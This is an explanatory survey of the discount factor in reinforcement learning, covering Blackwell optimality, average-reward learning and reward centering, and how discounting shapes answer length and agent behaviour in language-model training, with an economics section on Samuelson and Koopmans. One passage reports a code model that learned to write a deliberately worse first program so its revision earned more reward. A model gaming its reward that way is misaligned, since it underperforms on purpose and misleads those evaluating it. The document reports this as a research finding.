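Suppose two policies both earn 1 per step forever, but one of them also collects 100 on the first step. After T steps their averages differ by 100/T, which goes to zero. Both have an average reward of g = 1, so the average-reward criterion ranks them as equal. They would also rank as equal if one policy earned nothing during its first million steps.

But the relative values differ by 100. One fix is to choose the policy with the highest h among those with the highest g, called bias optimality. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) compares a policy that earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on with one that earns 0, 2, 0, 2. Both average 1, but their relative values are 0.5 and −0.5, so bias optimality favours the first policy, which earns its rewards earlier.

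Two policies can have the same average reward and the same relative value h. For example, a policy that earns 2 on the first step and nothing afterwards ties on both with one that earns 1 on each of the first two steps and then nothing. Separating them requires further terms of the expansion, which contain higher powers of 1−γ. In 1969, Arthur Veinott used these terms to define a sequence of criteria, each of which breaks ties left by the one before. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, note that with n states no ties that matter remain after the term in (1−γ)^(n−2).

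Average reward is least informative in tasks that end. If a terminal state gives no reward forever, every policy that reaches it has an average reward of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest connecting the end of each episode to the start of the next, which turns the task into a continuing one. But this can change the objective. A policy that earns a reward of 10 in 10 steps then ranks above one that earns 50 in 100 steps, although the second earns more per episode.

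### Blackwell optimality

Under Blackwell's stricter criterion, a policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. An extra 100 on the first step makes a policy better at every γ, so Blackwell optimality favours it. It also favours earning 2 immediately over earning 1 now and 1 on the next step, because 2 is more than 1 + γ for every γ below 1. A Blackwell optimal policy always has the highest average reward too. Economists use the related overtaking criterion, which compares running totals of undiscounted reward.

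It is not obvious that such a policy exists, since the best policy might keep changing as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the standard argument that it doesn't when there are finitely many states and actions:

- The value of a policy solves the linear equations (I − γP)V = r, so as a function of γ it is a ratio of two polynomials.
- The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio. Unless it is zero everywhere, it crosses zero only finitely many times.
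- There are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so there is a last crossing somewhere below 1. Beyond it, the ranking of policies never changes.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number such that, for every γ between it and 1, any policy optimal at γ is also Blackwell optimal. Anyone who knew this number could choose a slightly higher γ, solve an ordinary discounted problem, and get a policy with the best average reward. In the two-loop problem, the Blackwell discount factor is the crossover at 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803. Schneckenreither calculates this figure and notes that Mahadevan's original paper gave 0.75.

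This definition differs from an older one, which requires only that a given Blackwell optimal policy stay optimal at every higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik show the difference with a choice among three actions. The first is worth 1 at any γ, the second 6γ − 8γ², and the third (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is best up to γ = 0.25, worse than the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and best again from 0.5 on. But at 0.75 the third action is also worth 1, so a solver could return it, although it is worse than the first at every higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, whereas the older definition gives 0.5. The example also shows that raising γ can temporarily make the chosen policy worse by the standard of Blackwell optimality. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times before it settles.

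### How close to 1 it can be

A long delay is enough to push the Blackwell discount factor towards 1. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a small reward of ε per step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Walking is better when γ^H exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, the crossover is at γ = 0.955 for H = 100, 0.9954 for H = 1,000 and 0.99954 for H = 10,000.

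Knowing the crossover may not be enough, because the two choices have nearly equal values just above it. With a distance of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.9955, staying is worth 2.22 and walking 2.44. An algorithm that guarantees a value within 0.25 of the best could return the policy of staying, which earns 0.01 per step in the long run instead of the 1 from walking.

Chance can make the problem much worse. The following game simplifies a construction in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). A robot can rest for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to start flipping a fair coin, once per step. Ten heads in a row open a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and any tail sends the robot back to the start, where flipping again requires another −1. Playing has the higher average reward because the robot eventually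 reaches the room. But playing has the higher discounted value only if γ^10/(1−γ) exceeds 2^10, which requires an effective horizon of about 1,034 steps. Requiring twenty heads adds ten states and multiplies the horizon by about a thousand, to over a million steps.

Someone who doesn't know the Blackwell discount factor needs an upper bound on it. Grand-Clément and Petrik give one that covers every finite problem with rational rewards and probabilities. They show that each discount factor at which two policies' values cross is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and apply a theorem about how close two roots can be. Their bound is safe but very loose. For a problem with two states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it allows an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. The bound of Gaubert and colleagues reduces this to 144. Allamigeon and colleagues compare only policies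 that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials and implies a horizon of at most 3 for this problem.

Any bound for general problems must grow exponentially, as the coin game shows. But if a problem involves no chance and the aim is only the best average, a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough, according to a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that Gaubert and colleagues cite. Here n is the number of states, W is the largest reward in absolute value, and all rewards are whole numbers.

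When the rewards and probabilities are known, even a discount factor very close to one can be manageable. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming solves the discounted problem in time that depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, so their algorithm still runs in polynomial time. A learner that has to estimate the rewards and probabilities from experience can't use this method.

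### What a high discount factor costs a learner

The term g/(1−γ) in the expansion is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the learner still has to estimate it. In Schneckenreither's example of the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, the two actions have values of 100.502 and 100.482 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.02% in either one can reverse their order. Learning the large term also takes time, because a learner that starts from zero has to raise its estimate for every state to about 100.

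Returns also become noisier as γ approaches 1. If each reward has independent noise with variance σ², the return has variance σ²/(1−γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999.

Both effects increase the amount of data a learner needs. Gaubert and colleagues report that the best-known methods for unknown problems, including versions of Q-learning, need a number of samples that grows as 1/(1−γ)³, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by a thousand. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because it keeps the absolute error fixed while the values become ten times larger. The number of samples is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error, so if the error may also be ten times larger, the increase is only tenfold.

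Dewanto and Gallagher observed the trade-off when they ran Q-learning on a small navigation task whose Blackwell discount factor was about 0.83. Lower discount factors led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed learning. Q-learning reached the best average reward fastest with γ near 0.83, but finding that number normally requires solving the problem first. They also warn that a γ extremely close to 1 can defeat its purpose in practice. At γ = 0.999999, earning 2 now is worth only a millionth more than earning 1 now and 1 at the next step, and rounding errors can hide the difference.

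### Learning the average directly

If high discount factors make learning difficult, a learner might do better to maximize average reward directly. But in some problems, a policy's average reward becomes clear only after a very long time. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) describes a two-state process that starts in state 1, leaves it with probability p per step, and returns with a smaller probability p′. One policy earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and another does the reverse. With p = 0.001 and p′ = 0.0001, the first policy has the higher expected total for about 1,700 steps, yet its average is 0.09 and the other's is 0.91. With smaller probabilities, this misleading period can be arbitrarily long.

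Guarantees for average-reward learning therefore depend on a measure of how slow the problem is. One is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects where the agent is likely to be. Another is the span of h under an optimal policy, the largest relative value minus the smallest, which measures how much a good starting state is worth. In the two-state process the span is about 909. The span is never much larger than the mixing time and can be far smaller. For example, the cycle through A, B and C never mixes, because the starting state determines the position forever, but its span is only 2.

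The span also bounds how high γ has to be for discounting to approximate the average. In the exact form of the expansion, V_γ differs from g/(1−γ) by h(s) minus a weighted average of relative values. This difference is at most the span in absolute value, so (1−γ)V_γ is within (1−γ) × span of g. An effective horizon 1/(1−γ) above span/ε is therefore enough to keep the error below ε.

Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) use this connection in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*. Their algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, except that it multiplies each reward by 1−γ, which keeps the estimates between 0 and 1, and sets the discount factor and learning rate on a schedule. It estimates the average reward even though it still discounts.

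They compare their guarantees with earlier ones for weakly communicating problems when the learner can use a simulator to sample any state and action. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2022 on the number of samples any method needs in the worst case, and Lee and colleagues came close to it in 2025 with a more complicated algorithm. In the table, H is the span and ε is the permitted error in the average reward. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

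| Result | Samples per state and action | With H = 10 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method (2022) | H/ε² | 1,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, to find a policy (2025) | H²/ε² | 10,000 |
| Jiao and colleagues, to estimate the best average | H³/ε³ | 1 million |
| Jiao and colleagues, to find a policy | H⁵/ε⁵ | 10 billion |

Simple Q-learning has thus improved but is still far from the limit. In a 2024 analysis, a similar method needed the fifth power of the mixing time divided by ε to estimate the average, and the eighth power to find a policy. Jiao and colleagues also show that several learners that pool their estimates can divide the work almost evenly, with about H/ε rounds of communication.

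None of these bounds contains γ, but the distant future can still make a task harder to learn. H plays the role of the effective horizon, except that it is a property of the problem rather than of the objective the designer chose. A task with a small span can be easy to learn even if it never ends and its rewards aren't discounted.

### Subtracting the average

A learner can also keep a fixed discount factor and remove the large term from its estimates. Schneckenreither's 2020 algorithm estimates the average reward g separately and learns only the remainder, V_γ − g/(1−γ), for two discount factors at once. It uses the higher one, which can be 1, to select actions that are good in the long run, and the lower one to break ties among them in favour of earlier rewards.

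Naik and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2024, called reward centering, which works with almost any discounted method. The learner keeps a running estimate ḡ of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward before the usual update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[(R − ḡ) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This should help because, by the expansion, the estimates no longer have to include the term g/(1−γ), and the remainder approaches h as γ approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. In a continuing task, subtracting a constant from every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

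They first tested centering on value estimates for a fixed policy. An agent moved left or right at random along seven states. It received a reward of 7 for stepping off the right end and 1 for stepping off the left, and then returned to the middle. The average reward was 0.25, so without centering the estimates started with an error of about 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99. Centering reduced the error much faster, especially at 0.99. The final error was slightly higher than without centering, because the estimate of the average reward kept fluctuating.

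The running average can be inaccurate when a learner evaluates one policy while following another. In one test, the agent went right 70% of the time while estimating values for a policy that went right half the time. Its running average settled near 0.5 instead of 0.25. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 the values were off by 25, as much as they would be without centering. Naik and colleagues therefore used the prediction error that updates the values to adjust ḡ as well, which kept ḡ much closer to 0.25.

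With this adjustment, Naik and colleagues applied centering to Q-learning on several continuing tasks. On a queuing task, the centered version's performance did not deteriorate as γ approached 1. Adding a constant to all rewards made ordinary Q-learning much worse but did not affect the centered version, because subtracting the running average also removed the constant. They expected almost every reinforcement learning algorithm to benefit from centering.

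Later work supports a more modest conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several deep learning algorithms and three ways of estimating the average. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) used the plain running average with soft actor-critic, a widely used method for controlling simulated robots. It reports that the plain average can work as well as the more elaborate estimate, even though soft actor-critic learns from data collected under older policies. Performance still declined in some tasks when γ was large.

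The expansion suggests a reason for the decline. Centering removes a constant, so it can't reduce the variance of returns or shorten the delay between an action and its reward. A learner with centered rewards still has to estimate h, which remains difficult at any discount factor near 1 if the task has a large span.

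## No discounting when the task ends: total reward and the training of language models

A language model that learns to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning has a task that ends. It writes an answer token by token until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and earlier tokens receive no reward. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that the expected undiscounted return is then the probability of a correct answer, so training with γ = 1 maximises accuracy.

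A language model's answers have a limited length, so the total reward is finite even without discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. If each token were a step, the factor of 0.99 common elsewhere would be far too low, because the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for only about 0.00004 of the final reward.

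Researchers often also use γ = 1 for agents, which are language models that act over several turns by calling tools or issuing commands and reading the results. *EPO* (2025) does so in simulated household tasks and science experiments, where the only reward, 0 or 1, comes after the last turn. Every turn then has the same return, so the return doesn't show which turns mattered.

### Values that jump and rewards that never arrive

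Language-model training mostly uses policy gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the expected return and adjust the policy to increase it. Most proofs that these methods converge assume that γ is below 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) extends the theory to γ = 1 with no limit on the number of steps. It assumes that positive and negative rewards each have a finite expected total under every policy, which is true when the only reward comes at the end.

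Two problems remain even when total reward is finite, as Lee and Ryu show with a small example. In state 1, an agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1. In state 2, it can stay for 0 or leave for +1. After leaving either state, it receives nothing more.

The best choice in state 1 is to stay forever, for a total of 0. If the agent instead leaves with a fixed probability q > 0 on each step, it eventually leaves, however small q is, and its total is −1. The value jumps from −1 to 0 when q reaches zero, and a method that relies on small changes cannot detect the jump in advance. Discounting would smooth out the jump. At γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.09 for q = 0.001 and −0.01 for q = 0.0001, and it approaches 0 as q does.

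State 2 has an optimal value of 1. Leaving at once is worth 1, but so is staying for one more step, because the agent can still leave later. An agent that picks any action with the highest optimal value may therefore stay on every step and never collect the reward. Q-learning can fail in this way even if it has learned the optimal values exactly. At γ = 0.99, staying for a step would be worth 0.99, so there would be no tie. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem at γ = 1 because they use the value of the current policy, and a policy that always stays has a value of 0.

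A length limit removes both problems in principle. On the last permitted step in state 2, only leaving is worth 1, and the value of state 1 changes continuously with q. But the value can still change steeply. With a limit of 10,000 steps, raising q from 0 to 0.0001 lowers the value from 0 to −0.63.

### Policy gradients without discounting

A language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, all of them above zero. Lee and Ryu prove that the value is continuous as long as the policy gives every action some probability, as softmax does. All such policies allow the same transitions between states and differ only in how likely each transition is. The same states are therefore recurrent under all of them, meaning that the agent is certain to return to those states, and the rest are transient. In the example, state 1 is transient whenever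 q is above 0 and becomes recurrent only at q = 0, where the value jumps.

The restriction can exclude the best policy. In state 1, every policy that might leave earns −1, but staying forever earns 0. When Lee and Ryu ran their algorithms on this example, the gap remained. They prove that there is no gap if rewards are never negative, as when an answer earns 0 or 1.

Policy gradient methods rest on a theorem that gives the direction of improvement:

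∇V = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. The weight d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s. With discounting, a visit at step i adds γ^i to d(s), so d(s) is finite. At γ = 1, d(s) is infinite for a recurrent state because the policy visits it infinitely many times. This includes a terminal state, since the process stays there forever.

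Lee and Ryu replace d with the transient visitation measure, δ, which counts only visits to transient states. Leaving out the others is harmless. If the expected reward in a recurrent state were not zero, it would accumulate without limit and break the assumption of finite totals. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities between transient states, with zeros everywhere else. Its spectral radius is below 1, so

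(I − T)^(−1) = I + T + T² + …

is finite, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each transient state from each starting state. The value function is V = (I − T)^(−1) r, so T does the work of γP in the discounted theory. With δ in place of d, the gradient formula holds at γ = 1.

We can check the formula at state 1. An agent that leaves this state with probability q visits it 1/q times on average, and both actions there have a value of −1. Raising the probability of leaving lowers the probability of staying by the same amount, so the two terms in the formula cancel and the gradient is zero. This is correct, because the value is −1 for every positive q.

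Lee and Ryu also prove a convergence rate for natural policy gradient, a version of the method that accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. With a constant step size, the error after k updates is at most C/(k+1), where the constant C grows with the longest expected time that the comparison policy spends in transient states. That time serves as the effective horizon. The proofs show that γ = 1 is a sound objective for these methods, but they cover policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, so they don't show that a neural network will reach the optimum.

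### Accuracy first, then length

An agent that leaves state 2 with probability 0.001 per step takes 1,000 steps on average to leave, yet it earns the same total reward as one that leaves at once. Likewise, when a language model is trained with γ = 1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 20 tokens or 2,000.

Discounting changes this. If an answer ends at step τ, its only reward has a weight of γ^(τ−1), so

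expected return = E[γ^(τ−1) × success]

where success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When γ is close to 1, γ^(τ−1) is approximately 1 − (1−γ)(τ−1). Let p be the probability of success and L the average length of the successful answers. Averaging over those answers gives

expected return ≈ p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

Ayoub and colleagues show that the error is at most (1−γ)²(H−1)(H−2)/2, where H is the maximum length. As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes, so the policy with the highest accuracy p is best, and between policies with equal p, the shorter one is better. They prove that a Blackwell optimal policy, one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers.

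How close γ must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time with answers of 101 tokens, and another succeeds 76% of the time with answers of 21 tokens. The approximation gives a tie when

0.80 − 80(1−γ) = 0.76 − 15.2(1−γ)

so 1−γ is about 0.00062 and γ about 0.9994. If every successful answer has exactly the stated length, the exact condition is γ^80 = 0.95, which gives nearly the same result.

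| Discount factor γ | 80% success, 101 tokens | 76% success, 21 tokens | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.760 | longer answers |
| 0.9999 | 0.792 | 0.758 | longer answers |
| about 0.9994 | 0.750 | 0.750 | tie |
| 0.999 | 0.724 | 0.745 | shorter answers |
| 0.99 | 0.293 | 0.622 | shorter answers |

At the discount factor where the two policies tie, the effective horizon is about 1,560 tokens, 15 times the length of the longer answers. Discounting can therefore favour the less accurate policy even when the effective horizon is much longer than the answers. If the answers differed by 8,000 tokens instead of 80, γ would have to be above 0.999993 for the more accurate policy to have the higher discounted return.

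The formula contains only the length of successful answers because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Discounting therefore gives no direct reason to shorten wrong answers. A fixed penalty per token does, but it can also make giving up the better choice. Suppose a 200-token attempt at a hard question has a 5% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, its expected return is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so stopping immediately is better. With γ = 0.999 and no penalty, its expected return is about 0.04, so the attempt is still better than stopping. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a per-token penalty can encourage early stopping and considers discounting safer, although discounting also weakens the influence of distant rewards.

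A discount factor below one can also be used to measure length. *Length Value Model* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gives each token a reward of −(1−γ) and discounts later rewards by γ per token. With n tokens still to come, the return is −(1−γ^n), which lies between −1 and 0. At γ = 0.999 it is about −0.10 for 100 tokens and −0.63 for 1,000. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict this return and used its predictions to steer an already trained language model towards shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was about 63% at roughly 200 tokens, compared with 6% when they cut answers off at a fixed length.

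### Shorter answers at about the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models on maths problems with and without discounting, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

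They multiplied the reward for correctness by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning, excluding the final answer. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the entire response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or zeros from long numbers.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
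|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,263.9 | 800.1 |

The savings of 13% to 22% on GSM8K and MATH are fairly secure, because those figures are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each. The higher accuracy on AIME 2025 is less secure, because that test has only 30 problems and the gain is fewer than two of them.

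The equal accuracy partly results from how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They took the value that gave the shortest answers among those that matched or exceeded the undiscounted accuracy in training. The experiment therefore shows that each model had a suitable γ, not that every γ slightly below 1 is harmless. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values consistently shortened its answers but could also reduce accuracy. They also sometimes let the discounted runs generate more answers so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens, which gave the discounted model more attempts to learn from.

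The approximation doesn't capture the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of returns within a group. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, of 101 and 201 tokens. At γ = 1, both have an advantage of zero. At γ = 0.9999, their returns are 0.990 and 0.980, but after the division their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as in a group with one correct and one wrong answer. When every answer in a group is correct, the pressure toward shorter answers therefore hardly weakens as γ approaches 1. Ayoub and colleagues found that they had to penalize each update for moving too far from a recent version of the model, because the model could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

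Discounting can also change how a model reasons. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used separate discount factors for different rewards. A low factor worked best for a penalty on repeated text, because the penalty then mostly affected the tokens just before it. The reward for correctness needed a higher factor. With a lower one, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned those that did not seem to lead to an answer soon.

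### Discounting between turns

For agents, researchers usually discount per turn, treating each response as a single action. In the number-guessing game of Liu and colleagues, smaller discount factors led to fewer guesses. When γ was 0.9, a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, learned to halve the remaining range with each guess. In one game it guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left 22 as the only possibility. When γ was 0.999, it repeated a guess and used up all ten without finding the number.

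Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of an incentive to finish early. At γ = 0.9, a reward on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 and one on the tenth 0.39, while at 0.999 both are worth more than 0.99. But an agent that runs out of guesses misses the reward for finding the number at any γ, so indifference to delay can explain slow play but not failure to find the number. The lower discount factor may also have made good early guesses easier to recognise during training.

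Discounting had the opposite effect in a harder setting. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. A task might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms, and executable checks test whether the apps end up in the right state. *ProCredit* ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the agent for any increase in the share that passed, plus a reward of 1 for completing the whole task. It then credited each turn with its own reward and all later ones, discounted by γ per turn.

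They compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with three training runs each, on 168 test tasks. Without discounting, the agents completed 71.5% of the tasks at 4 billion parameters, 78.2% at 9 billion and 78.7% at 35 billion. With γ = 0.95, they completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%. The discounted runs had standard deviations of 2.5, 5.7 and 7.4 points, so the difference for the smallest model could be noise. The differences for the two larger models are less likely to be noise, particularly because another training method, GiGPO, showed the same pattern. Agents trained with it at 35 billion parameters completed 57.0% of tasks with γ = 0.95 and 74.4% with γ = 1.

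Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the credit that earlier turns receive for those rewards is multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.95, each added turn reduces that credit by 5%, even if the turn was a useful check. In training groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the shortest attempt had the highest average in only 5% to 16% of groups.

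The agents learned to take fewer turns, which hurt performance most on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often agents trained with ordinary GRPO had solved them. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Tasks | Average turns, γ = 1 | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
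| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

At 4 billion parameters, success fell by less than a point on easy tasks, about 5 points on medium ones and 2 on hard ones.

### Why the same change helps in one case and hurts in another

How much discounting reduces a delayed reward depends on the length of the episode as well as on γ. Six guesses at γ = 0.9 involve five steps of delay, which leave 59% of the reward. At γ = 0.95, twenty steps of delay leave about 36%, and thirty leave 21%. A 200-token answer with a per-token γ of 0.9999 keeps 98%. The factor of 0.95 in the AppWorld experiment was therefore a heavier discount than 0.9 over six guesses, even though it is closer to 1.

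By the same calculation, at γ = 0.95, an extra turn that delays the final reward increases the expected discounted reward only if it raises the probability of success by more than about 5% of its current value, for instance from 80% to over 84%. Many sensible precautions, such as rereading a list before changing it, wouldn't help that much. At γ = 0.99, the probability must rise by only about 1% of its current value, from 80% to about 80.8%.

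This may be why milder discounting has worked for some agents. *Turn-PPO* (2025) found that 0.99 per turn was stable and near-optimal on WebShop, a simulated online shop. That value leaves 82% of the reward after twenty steps. Ma and colleagues tested 0.95 because it was GiGPO's default, and they tried nothing between 0.95 and 1. Their result is strong evidence against 0.95 in tasks of this length, but it doesn't rule out 0.99. Ayoub and colleagues, by contrast, searched for a γ that preserved accuracy, so their method would have rejected a discount as heavy as the one Ma and colleagues tested if it did similar damage.

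The experiments also discounted different things. Ayoub and colleagues discounted a single reward for the whole answer and gave every token the result. Ma and colleagues discounted separately from each turn, so early turns received less credit than late ones for the same success. They also kept a second, undiscounted comparison between whole attempts. At γ = 0.95 the agent therefore learned from two objectives that could conflict, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discounting.

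*Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) varied γ from 0.5 to 1 for agents that act in text environments and operate phones and computers. Higher values encouraged the agents to gather information before acting, but very high ones made them explore so much that their decisions got worse. The method also multiplies an explicit reward for exploration by γ², so γ's effect doesn't come only from discounting delayed rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a conventional per-turn discount to reasoning with tools, and reports that the right γ was crucial to training.

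*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) uses γ for something other than discounting. A model writes a program and then revises it, earning r_1 for the first version and r_2 for the second. The objective is (r_2 − r_1) + γr_1, which equals r_2 − (1−γ)r_1. The later reward has full weight at every γ, and γ only determines how much a higher r_1 lowers the objective. At γ = 0, the model often learned to write a worse first version so that the revision would be a bigger improvement. At γ = 1, the first version had no effect on the objective, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. The value chosen was 0.5. These results are not evidence for or against discounting delayed rewards.

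Task difficulty explains much of the remaining difference. In the guessing game, the fastest strategy is also the most reliable, so lowering γ creates no trade-off between speed and success. On school maths problems, models seem able to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. On AppWorld, longer attempts succeeded more often, especially on hard tasks.

Yet the discounted objective doesn't fully explain the losses on hard tasks. As a rough check, we can multiply each success rate in the table of AppWorld results by the weight that γ = 0.95 gives to a reward on the last turn of an attempt of average length. On easy tasks, the agent trained with discounting scores 0.45 and the agent trained without it scores 0.43. On medium tasks, both score about 0.27. On hard tasks, the agent trained with discounting scores 0.030 and the other scores 0.041, so the discounted agent does worse even by the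 standard it was partly trained on. An agent that could choose its behaviour separately for each task would have kept the longer attempts on hard tasks.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every task, so a habit of finishing quickly can spread from easy tasks to hard ones. Another of Ma and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. They discounted only in groups where every attempt had succeeded, which should only favour faster successful attempts over slower ones. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model still took fewer turns, 28.1 instead of 31.2, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. Over all tasks, the success rate fell by 4.5 points for this model and 4.3 points for the largest one, but did not fall for the smallest.

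## The discount factor as a preference in dynamic economics

In a model that explains how much a household saves, the discount factor β describes how much the household cares about its own future, and a wrong value leads to wrong predictions. An economist therefore has less freedom in choosing it than someone training a language model, who can try several discount factors and keep the one that works best. When a government plans for people who are not yet born, its choice of β is also a moral judgement.

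### From Samuelson's formula to Koopmans's axioms

The discounted-utility model comes from a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much utility people get from different incomes, and needed choices over time to do it.

Samuelson imagined a person spending a sum of money over a fixed period, while the unspent part earns interest at rate r. If the person maximises utility discounted at rate ρ, marginal utility (the value of a little extra spending) must change over time in proportion to e^((ρ−r)t). Suppose r is 5%, ρ is 2%, and spending rises from 100 to 120 a week over ten years. Marginal utility at 120 must then be e^(−0.3), or 74%, of marginal utility at 100. To find ρ, Samuelson suggested looking for the interest rate at which spending stays constant, because r and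 ρ are then equal.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utilities, and he rejected any connection between this kind of utility and welfare. He later pointed out that the wine a person drank yesterday can affect how much they want wine today, which the formula leaves out. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest rather than to evidence that people behave this way.

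The model gained a firmer basis when Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from preferences instead of a formula. He considered a person who ranks endless programs of consumption, and proved that a few simple postulates about the ranking imply impatience for broad classes of programs. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version that leads to the discounted sum itself. Its main conditions are these:

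- Stationarity: if two programs start with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else forward by one doesn't change which program the person prefers.
- Independence: how the person trades consumption in the first period against the second doesn't depend on what comes later.
- Sensitivity: consumption in the first period matters.
- Tail robustness: changes far enough in the future don't reverse a strict preference between a program and a constant one.

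Given standard requirements such as continuity, these conditions hold exactly when the person ranks programs by Σ β^t u(c_t), with a unique β strictly between 0 and 1. Independence allows the utilities to be added, and stationarity makes their weights change by the same factor, β, each period. β must be below 1 because the person can compare programs that stay constant forever, and their sums would otherwise be infinite.

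Impatience therefore depends on the infinite horizon, since someone who plans for 50 years can have a β of 1 or more without any infinite sums. Stationarity also may not describe real people. Laibson's present-biased consumers, for example, violate it. According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans didn't claim that the model was psychologically or morally plausible, but economists came to treat his axioms as support for it.

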